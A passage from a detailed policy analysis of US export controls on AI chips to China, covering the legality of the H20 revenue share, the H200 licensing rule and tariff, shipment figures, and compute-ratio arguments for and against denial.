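The members of Congress who had objected in July also objected to the payment. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that would give the government an incentive to license technology that improved China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on his committee, called the payment a dangerous misuse of export controls. Six Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Trump asking him to reverse course.

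### The two legal objections

Peter Harrell, a lawyer who had worked on international economics in the Biden White House, was among the first to point out that the Constitution prohibits export taxes. Article I provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this strictly, and in *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998) it unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The Court held that the government may charge exporters for a service, but that the charge must roughly match their use of it, which a percentage of cargo value does not. A 15% share of revenue is more than a hundred times that rate and doesn't pay for any service.

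The government's best defence rests on the words "from any State" in the constitutional clause. An H20 could travel from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. American export law covers such a shipment, but it is far from clear that the clause does.

The second objection rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its present authority. One provision, 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The provision applies wherever the chips are made. A defender could argue that Nvidia would pay on its sales, after BIS had finished considering the application. But Trump said he had demanded the money in exchange for approval, so the payment is hard to separate from the consideration of the application. This makes the statute a more serious obstacle than the Constitution.

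Defenders could answer both objections by arguing that the companies paid voluntarily, so the payments were gifts rather than taxes or fees, and that Nvidia was free to keep its money and forgo the licences. But only the government could lift the ban, and it asked for the money while deciding whether to do so. In disputes over building permits, the Supreme Court has held that officials may not demand unrelated payments in exchange for a permit, even from an applicant with no right to one. It has not extended that reasoning to export licences, where judges usually defer to the president.

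A court might never have had to decide whether the payment was lawful. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious companies to bring a case, but both needed more export licences from the Commerce Department, which gave them a reason not to. Members of Congress and taxpayers generally cannot sue merely because they think a payment is unlawful. Even so, Nvidia's August 2025 filing listed any government request for a share of revenue among the things that could expose the company to litigation, according to Capital Brief.

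The 25% tariff that the government later charged on H200s avoids the constitutional objection, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports.

### What Nvidia sold and what it paid

The arrangement never became a regulation. Kress told investors in late August 2025 that the US government had not published a regulation codifying the requirement, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia wrote in its February 2026 annual report that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% or more but had still published nothing to require it, and it repeated this in May. By August 2026 Nvidia no longer mentioned the 15% when it described the H20 licences, which by then were of no practical use.

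Nvidia sold very few H20s under the licences. In August 2025, Kress had suggested that the company might ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth in the following quarter if political conditions allowed. On the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia reported about $50 million for that quarter, and Kress said that large orders had never materialised. The total in the annual report was about $60 million, roughly 0.5 per cent of estimated 2024 sales and less than a tenth of what a single customer outside China had bought after the ban.

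Although Washington now allowed H20 sales, Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia said in its August 2026 filing that Chinese government restrictions had left it unable to sell its H20 inventory.

A 15% share of $60 million in sales would have given the US government $9 million. Nvidia's filings describe the government's expectation of a share but do not record a payment. No regulation required the company to pay, so $9 million is best treated as the most it owed at that rate, and it may have owed nothing.

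AMD sold more, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had said in December that the company had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the 15%. If it paid that share on all these sales, the government received about $59 million. Even with the most generous assumptions, the two companies together would have paid less than $70 million on these sales, compared with the $1.8 billion implied by Nvidia's earlier business.

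### Security controls as bargaining material

Critics of the reversal also objected to the government taking a share of the revenue. They argued that if the government restricts a chip because it is dangerous, it should not sell exemptions, because a payment to the US Treasury does nothing to keep an H20 out of a Chinese supercomputer. If the chip is harmless, the government had no good reason to impose a $4.5 billion loss on an American company.

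The trade talks don't fit this dilemma, because most controlled goods lie somewhere between harmless and intolerable, and a government can reasonably accept a small risk to remove a larger one. Losing access to magnets, for example, would affect the production of fighter aircraft and missiles as well as cars. The Export Control Reform Act also lists foreign policy alongside national security as a purpose of export controls, so using them to get a concession from another government can fit the law's purposes.

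Washington did openly use some controls in this way. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in early July as the magnet agreement took effect. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Nvidia News Stories Of 2025* (2025) quotes a New York Times report that Nvidia's chips had given Trump "a powerful bargaining lever with a variety of countries" and had figured in peace negotiations.

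Trading away one export control gives the other side a reason to ask for the next. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. In October, after BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced far broader controls on rare earths. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. This looks like the pattern the former officials had predicted, although China had used rare earths as leverage before the H20 became part of the negotiations and might have done so again regardless of what happened to the chip.

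Bargaining also makes it harder to persuade allies to restrict their exports. The United States has asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling chipmaking equipment to China, at considerable cost, arguing that the restrictions protect everyone's security. Those governments have less reason to accept the cost if Washington may trade away its own restrictions.

China released more magnets after the London talks, but it is unclear how much allowing H20 sales contributed. The Americans had also offered lower tariffs and renewed access to chip-design software, and no public evidence separates the effects of these concessions. Beijing's later treatment of the H20 suggests that it did not value the chip very highly, or at least that it wanted the right to buy the chip more than the chip itself.

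The revenue share is much harder to defend than the swap for magnets. It got nothing from China, reduced no security risk, and gave the government a financial interest in approving sales it was supposed to judge on other grounds. The government ended up collecting too little to have influenced anyone, but in August 2025 officials could expect more than a billion dollars a year.

The revenue-sharing deal also made a licensing decision depend on a conversation between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, reports that Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated at Nvidia in November 2026, and that the company had given $25 million towards the president's White House ballroom. This does not prove that Nvidia bought a licence. But an exporter that negotiates its terms privately, without a published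 rule, has no assurance that they will last, and neither Congress nor a competitor can check whether the government would offer them to anyone else.

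## How the stronger H200 was approved and sold, until shipments stopped

When Trump described the H20 deal in August 2025, he said he might also let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. Nvidia was developing one, the B30A, and had given samples to several Chinese customers. In early November, the White House refused to allow its sale. A month later, Trump approved sales of the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had not weakened. It does 8-bit calculations only about a fifth more slowly than the B30A would have.

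### The refusal of the B30A

Huang lobbied for the B30A in the weeks before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October 2025. On the way there, Trump told reporters he expected to discuss Blackwell with Xi. Afterwards he said they had talked about chips, but not Blackwell.

The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that his advisers had talked him out of it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, trade representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed the sale, warning that it would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. In July, Lutnick had defended the H20 on the grounds that it was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, an argument that did not apply to a current-generation product. Sacks, the best-known advocate of chip sales inside the administration, feared losing the Chinese market to Huawei.

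Trump then said in a television interview that the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself. The Information, a technology publication, reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not let Nvidia sell the B30A. BIS did not have to publish anything, because a chip that fast already needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in a year or two, once Nvidia had moved on to better ones.

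### The announcement of 8 December 2025

Trump announced the H200 decision on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that he had told Xi that Nvidia could ship the chip to approved customers in China, that Xi had responded positively, and that 25% would go to the US government. He said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, under conditions that kept national security strong. He also complained that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. The deal did not include Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

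Trump's post had made national security a condition of the sales. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) presented it as their purpose, saying in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* that the United States would allow the shipments "to strengthen national security". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, added that export controls should change as technology does and that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

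Bloomberg reported more specific reasons from inside the administration. Officials had concluded that the H200 would add little risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, and that American customers would keep a lead of about 18 months in the chips available to them.

The H200 was from an older generation than the B300, but older chips can still be powerful. IFP estimated that matching a B300 cluster would cost about 20% more with B30As and about 50% more with H200s, so allowing the H200 but not the B30A raised a Chinese developer's costs by about a quarter.

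### Which chips the January 2026 rule admits

On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule that carried out the decision. The rule took effect two days later. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit, which had no equivalent in the 2023 thresholds, counts all the memory attached to the chip, so a maker cannot get around it by moving some of the memory off the package.

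| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | 4,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X, AMD's rival to the H200, falls under the first limit by less than 1%, so BIS appears to have set the limit to include existing products. The B30A fails only because of its speed with 4-bit numbers. Scored on 8-bit numbers instead, it would get about 20,000 and pass.

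Nvidia could not qualify for the new policy by switching off the 4-bit circuits and applying again, because BIS also limited the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. BIS states that requirement only in the rule's introduction, but the regulatory text has a similar effect. It ties the number of chips a company may send to China to the number it has sold to American customers, and a chip designed only for China would have no American sales. Since 2022 Nvidia had responded to each new limit by making a special version for China. For chips above the older thresholds, the January rule replaced that practice with sales of standard products.

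### What an exporter must certify

An exporter has to support each application with a set of certifications. Officials review applications that lack them under the old presumption of denial, and supplying them all does not guarantee a licence. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

The exporter must first show that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that the sales will not use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the American market.

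A volume cap limits the computing power a company may export to China and Macau in a given model to 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP and counts American shipments from the model's launch to the date of the application, so the cap reflects several years of American sales.

Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test the chips there. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country and have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller. It may test a sample that it chooses from each batch. BIS said in its press release that the tests would verify performance "and security", but the rule lists only technical specifications, such as TPP, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. Because the H200 is a standard product whose specifications Nvidia publishes, such a test can catch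 a mislabelled shipment, but it cannot show who will use the chips.

Other conditions deal with users. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no blacklisted company is involved in the deal. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include most of its customers. A buyer that rents out computing power also needs BIS's agreement to share the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) with anyone not named in the licence application.

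### How an import tariff does the work of an export fee

Trump had promised the government 25%, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The day after BIS issued its rule, he signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that customs collects the tariff when Nvidia brings the chip into the United States for the test the BIS rule requires. Nvidia then exports the chip to China under the licence.

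A direct shipment from Taiwan to China would avoid the tariff, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from outside the United States. The proclamation exempts chips imported for American data centres, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China. It also rules out the refund that American customs law normally allows when an importer re-exports goods. Without that exclusion, Nvidia could have reclaimed nearly all of the tariff.

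The proclamation defines the taxed chips by two narrow performance ranges. The first, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second includes the MI325X. The H100 falls within the BIS limits but is not subject to the tariff because its memory is slower. CNAS inferred that the administration would license only the two chips on which it could collect the 25% tariff.

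CNAS judged that routing the chips through the United States "might plausibly" get around the ban on export taxes, but a challenger could point out that the chips make the trip only because BIS requires it. The 25% tariff may also bring the government less than 25% of Nvidia's revenue from the chips, because it applies to the value declared at import, which can be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

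### The cap in numbers

The rule sets the cap as a proportion, and Nvidia does not publish its H200 sales by country. CNAS calculated an approximate number using Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. CNAS estimated that two million of these were H200s, since the H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024.

CNAS estimated the American share from where the world's computing power is located. In early 2025, the United States had 74.4% of it, and countries other than the United States and China had 11.5%. The United States therefore had about 87% of the computing power outside China, which CNAS rounded down to 85%.

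2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

By this estimate, Nvidia could send China up to 850,000 H200s. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. If the administration licensed every chip the rule allows, including the H100, the total would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million.

Both inputs are rough. CNAS's 85% figure covers the location of all kinds of computing power, not H200s specifically. If only 70% of H200s had gone to American sites, the cap would be 700,000. The cap's approximate size is more certain than its exact value. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the cap would have allowed China to import roughly twice its own production. The cap was also close to the total computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

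The cap will not grow much, because American buyers began moving to Blackwell in early 2025 and few now order H200s. CNAS, which opposes the sales, concedes that the American lead will widen if American computing power keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed. It worries more that the administration will later apply the same formula to Blackwell. CNAS also regards the rule as a statement of current policy, so officials could lift the cap at any time.

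### Doubts about enforcement

CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". It objected to the supply condition because the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and the same kind of packaging as Blackwell. TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output for 2026. Given these shortages, CNAS could not see how an exporter could honestly promise that sales to China would not reduce supply for American buyers. The condition also does not protect buyers in allied countries.

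This objection is weaker for chips that Nvidia had already made. Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock, while Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. Selling existing stock takes no new manufacturing capacity, and 700,000 chips would have used up most of the cap. The supply condition would mainly have affected any new production, which Nvidia was discussing with TSMC.

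CNAS's doubts about the users are harder to answer. A company can pass chips on once they are inside China, and a front company can hide the real buyer. CNAS pointed to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Huawei had probably used to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Large, well-known companies such as Alibaba have less reason to resell chips they badly need, but they rent out computing power. Chinese law also requires them to assist the military and security services, and CNAS thought it unrealistic to expect them to report customers to the US government against the Communist Party's wishes. It also cited research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters of them were civilian companies that reported no state ownership.

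As a partial remedy, CNAS proposed that chips report their location, using technology that Nvidia had reportedly developed. This would help show when a buyer had moved its chips, but would not identify anyone using them remotely.

The administration argued in its defence that officials would keep control of each licence. In the rule, BIS said it would "routinely confirm" the exporters' certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but it did not explain how it would check a data centre in China. By July, Kessler was relying on a different argument. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exporters had shipped very few chips under the licences, "so it's trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The low shipments were reassuring about the first half of 2026, but they did not answer CNAS's question about what would happen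 if exporters used the licences in full.

### Deliveries in 2026

The American approvals produced few sales for most of the year. Washington had cleared about ten companies by May, but Chinese customs blocked the chips and Nvidia had not delivered any. Kessler's testimony on 14 July was the first official confirmation that some had shipped.

In August Beijing began to issue import permits case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten companies had the maximum allowance, American officials had approved a million chips, slightly more than CNAS's estimate of the cap under their own rule.

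On 28 August, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the company's forecast for the next quarter still included no revenue from Chinese data centres. That quarter, which ended on 25 October, brought in $2.4 billion.

That was much more than the roughly $60 million of H20s that Nvidia had sold under the previous year's licences. Licensed sales to China still made up only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on them came to about $600 million.

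### How many chips $2.4 billion bought

Nvidia does not disclose how many H200s it sold to China, but the price allows a rough estimate. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per chip.

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000 chips

This is a little over a tenth of the 850,000 chips allowed under CNAS's estimate of the cap.

Chinese server prices give a lower figure. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to roughly $37,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. If Nvidia had received that much per chip, it would have sold about 64,000 chips, or 8% of the cap. The October price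 can't be used for this estimate because resellers, not Nvidia, collected the markup. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* reports that a university paid a similar premium that month, buying two H200s for 437,350 yuan each, more than twice Nvidia's planned price.

A person familiar with the deliveries told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That would mean tens of thousands of the chips were on the mainland, consistent with either estimate.

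Another figure in the same Reuters report is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Two people said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval for large-scale imports. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. That is nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter, so most of them cannot be chips it recorded as sales to China then.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned the chips. The number is close to the stock Reuters reported in December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* describes an inventory of about that size that the company had struggled to find a use for. The article also warns that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips.

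The stockpile may count toward the cap, because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and the cap applies to exports rather than sales. Chips in use in China make up a small fraction of the cap. But if Nvidia exported all 600,000 stockpiled chips under the January rule, that unused stock, which is within reach of Chinese buyers, took up about 70% of the cap, and the chips Nvidia had sold brought the total to about 80%. No public record shows who owns the stockpile or which licences covered its export.

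### The halt and Huang's return

On 17 November, Kress told investors for the first time that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She also said Nvidia had left them out of its forecast, but that alone would have been weak evidence that shipments had stopped, since Nvidia had also forecast no sales in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth.

She gave no reason, but at least three are plausible. Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, so sending more chips would only have added to the stockpile in Hong Kong. BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before. Nvidia was also under scrutiny after Huang's resignation. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the same day as the halt. Harvey Jones, the board's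 chair, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Beijing's restrictions explain the halt best, because they were already limiting sales before Huang resigned or BIS issued the new rule. But they had been in place all year without stopping Nvidia from shipping, so the events of November may have affected the timing.

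Nvidia could easily afford to stop the shipments. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 3%. That 3% is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia had earned from licensed sales to China in any quarter.

The halt applied only to chips that need a licence. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. AsiaOne puts the cards' combined list price at more than $35 billion, over fourteen times the quarter's H200 sales, though these were orders, not deliveries.

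Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. It announced that its new export-control committee, made up entirely of independent directors, was hiring lawyers with national security experience, and that the company would appoint a chief compliance officer. The announcement did not mention the H200 or sales to China. Trump welcomed Huang back but said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into whether it had followed the export rules, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. By 5 December, Nvidia had not announced that it would resume H200 shipments.

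## The case for denial: keeping a lead in computing power

Supporters of denial wanted to keep the H200 out of China long before Nvidia stopped shipping it. They argue that with fewer chips, and so less computing power, China's developers train weaker models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Weaker and scarcer AI, they say, leaves China with less military, economic and political power than it would otherwise have.

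The arithmetic behind the claim about compute is sound, but the result depends on how many chips China gets by other means. It is harder to show how much compute matters to a model's quality, and harder still to show how much a slightly better model increases a country's power.

Several of the best-known advocates have a stake in the outcome. Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, a fellow at IFP, both worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so they are defending controls from their own time in government. Matt Pottinger, who signed the July 2025 letter against H20 sales, heads a firm that sells research on China. Dario Amodei has the most direct commercial interest. His company, Anthropic, develops the Claude models, competes with cheaper Chinese models and needs the same scarce chipmaking capacity. In January 2025 he and Pottinger wrote a newspaper article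 urging the incoming Trump administration to tighten the controls. These interests don't settle who is right, since Amodei stands to gain from denial and Huang from sales.

### The compute advantage as a ratio

The compute advantage compares the new AI compute that each country obtains in a given period:

Compute advantage = new US compute ÷ new Chinese compute

In its October 2025 report on the B30A, IFP estimated this ratio for 2026, using the performance of one B300 as its unit. It made three main assumptions:

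- American companies' chips would add up to 6.89 million B300 equivalents. Nvidia would account for 4.34 million of them, or 63%, which was its share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity.
- Chinese companies would make 167,000. IFP averaged two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, and added half again for other Chinese designers.
- Of the American chips that did not go to China, buyers in the United States would get 75% and buyers elsewhere 25%.

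If China imports and smuggles nothing, the ratio is:

(0.75 × 6,890,000) ÷ 167,000 = 31

In IFP's mildest export scenario, China buys B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output, because China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. That adds about 1.13 million B300 equivalents to the Chinese side:

5,170,000 ÷ (167,000 + 1,130,000) = 4.0

This assumes that factories can make the extra chips. If they can't, the American total drops to 4.32 million and the ratio falls to 3.3.

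| IFP's scenario for 2026 | Ratio if factories can make extra chips | Ratio if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of American chips | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all American companies' planned output | 1.6 | 0.9, a Chinese lead of 1.1 |

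(For the 1.6 in the last row, IFP's text says that China buys 31% of planned output, but only 45% reproduces the result. The 31% is China's share of the enlarged total.)

IFP's headline figures, a fall from 31 to less than 4, compare perfect enforcement with large legal sales. IFP's own smuggling assumption, taken from a CNAS estimate for 2024, lowers the starting figure to about 11. The most aggressive scenario, in which China takes the lead, is also unlikely, because Google and Amazon would have to send nearly half their chip output to China, and they mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them.

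For the H200, IFP compared chips by their 8-bit speed instead of their TPP. Based on the chips' specifications, this makes Chinese output about 50% higher, or 250,000 B300 equivalents, and the ratio without exports is 21, the low end of IFP's range. If American developers learn to make full use of 4-bit numbers, about 70% of new American compute becomes three times as fast, and the ratio rises to 49, the high end.

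IFP's executive summary gives a single range for this advantage under unrestricted H200 sales, from 6.7 down to 1.2. The body of the report gives 4.0 to 1.3 for 8-bit work and 6.7 to 2.1 for 4-bit work. The summary's top figure seems to come from the 4-bit case and its bottom figure from the 8-bit case, so the separate ranges are better to use. IFP's assumptions give roughly 3.9 for the mildest 8-bit scenario, close to the published 4.0. They give about 1.2 for the most extreme one, but the inputs are too rough to settle whether that figure should be 1.2 or 1.3.

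### How the ratio moves with the number of chips

An H200 is about 44% as fast as a B300 at 8-bit calculations. The table below uses IFP's production figures and assumes no smuggling and no drop in American purchases because of sales to China.

| H200s reaching China in a year | Ratio with 8-bit numbers | Ratio with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 49 |
| 89,000 (upper estimate of Nvidia's reported sales) | 18 | 43 |
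| 690,000 (those sales plus the reported Hong Kong stockpile) | 9 | 22 |
| 850,000 (CNAS's estimate of the legal cap) | 8 | 20 |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 3 | 8 |

The first chips exported would reduce the US lead the most because China makes so few of its own. About 560,000 H200s would double China's new compute and halve the ratio of US to Chinese compute. For the same reason, errors in the estimate of Chinese production change the ratio a lot. With CNAS's lower estimate, the ratio without exports rises from 21 to 30.

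The figure of three million comes from McGuire, who worked out what would happen if Nvidia exported that many H200s in 2026 and another 4.5 million in 2027. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei, he found that China could not match the first year's imports with a year of its own production until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the three million chips equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, then the largest in operation. McGuire did not consider the quantity extreme, because it was about 9% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce in 2026, and China had provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls.

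Nvidia had sold an estimated 64,000 to 89,000 H200s by late October, 2–3% of McGuire's figure. He had presented that figure as a possibility rather than a forecast, and BIS later set a cap that would have ruled it out. But he also misjudged Beijing when he called its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing then spent most of 2026 holding back the better chips as well. The sales were too small to test his warning. The 600,000 chips reportedly sitting in Hong Kong would change the ratio far more if Beijing let them in.

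These ratios cover only new chips, and chips last for years. IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputers already built at about five to one. A year of strict denial would raise that ratio only gradually, and the effect of a year of heavy sales would last several more years. The calculation also counts chips by who buys them, so it leaves out American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

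### What developers do with more compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on larger training runs. Researchers try an idea on a small model and then on bigger ones, because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one. A company with a tenth of the compute must test fewer ideas or test them on smaller models, where the results are less informative. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

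Serving customers uses up chips too. Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand took most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts of compute to its next generation. Other Chinese developers have made similar complaints. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek blamed a smaller training budget for its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world in the model's technical paper in December 2025. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

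Zhipu AI's and Alibaba's statements that they are short of chips are good evidence that the controls hampered Chinese developers. Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, and Alibaba sells computing services, so neither had much to gain by advertising a weakness. Developers do have some reason to claim a shortage, because they want more chips and it excuses a weaker model. The statements also don't show how much better the models would have been without the controls.

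### The argument over DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the underlying model, V3, cost about $5.6 million on 2,048 H800s. Investors sold Nvidia's shares heavily, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to learn to do without large amounts of compute.

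DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was the rental value of the chips for one training run, and it left out salaries, experiments and failed attempts. The run also used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what a developer could do without American chips.

DeepSeek's R1 really was efficient to train, though. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1's took ten times as many. R1 came out just four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

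Amodei replied that month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's result was roughly in line with the trend. American companies, he said, could use the same methods on far more chips. On this view, greater efficiency makes computing power more valuable and doesn't remove the need for it.

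Whether that reply works depends on whether poorer developers gain more from efficiency than richer ones do. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. Epoch AI looked at three ways the poorer side might gain more. Poorer developers could invent better methods, but most experiments need compute, and richer companies also pay more for talent. They could copy other companies' methods, but richer companies can copy theirs too, especially when Chinese developers publish their models. Or they could train on a stronger model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation.

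Epoch AI thought distillation helped the most. It guessed, with low confidence, that the technique narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. One developer, using a process that included distillation, beat similar open models with a sixth of the training data. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's share of those exchanges might have come to 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to a smaller model.

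The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a November report, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But Axios quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is too good for distillation to explain. Ball's view deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people attributed its rivals' success to copying.

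Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, weakens the case for denial because it gives a Chinese company some of the benefit of American compute over the internet, without importing a chip. But distillation only helps a developer catch up. To move ahead, the developer has to make its own discoveries, which requires experiments that use compute.

More compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 120 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Grok 4 scored 147 and Kimi K2 Thinking 145, with overlapping margins of error.

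### How long a lead the ratio could buy

A compute ratio of 21 does not make American models 21 times better. Each further improvement in a model takes a multiple of the compute that went into the last one, so it makes more sense to translate a ratio into time. A rough formula is:

Lead in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. McGuire reports that the compute in a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If methods also improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, effective compute grows about 17-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute but equally good methods would then be about ten months behind (ln(10) ÷ ln(17) ≈ 0.8 years). Counting only growth in raw compute would give 19 months, but the follower can use newer methods than the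 leader had when it used that much compute.

By the same formula, halving the compute ratio shortens the lead by about three months. McGuire's three million H200s would shorten it by about eight months, and the quantity Nvidia actually sold by less than three weeks. These estimates are crude because they rest on the assumption that developers' budgets follow the national totals, and because they leave out distillation, which would make every estimate smaller.

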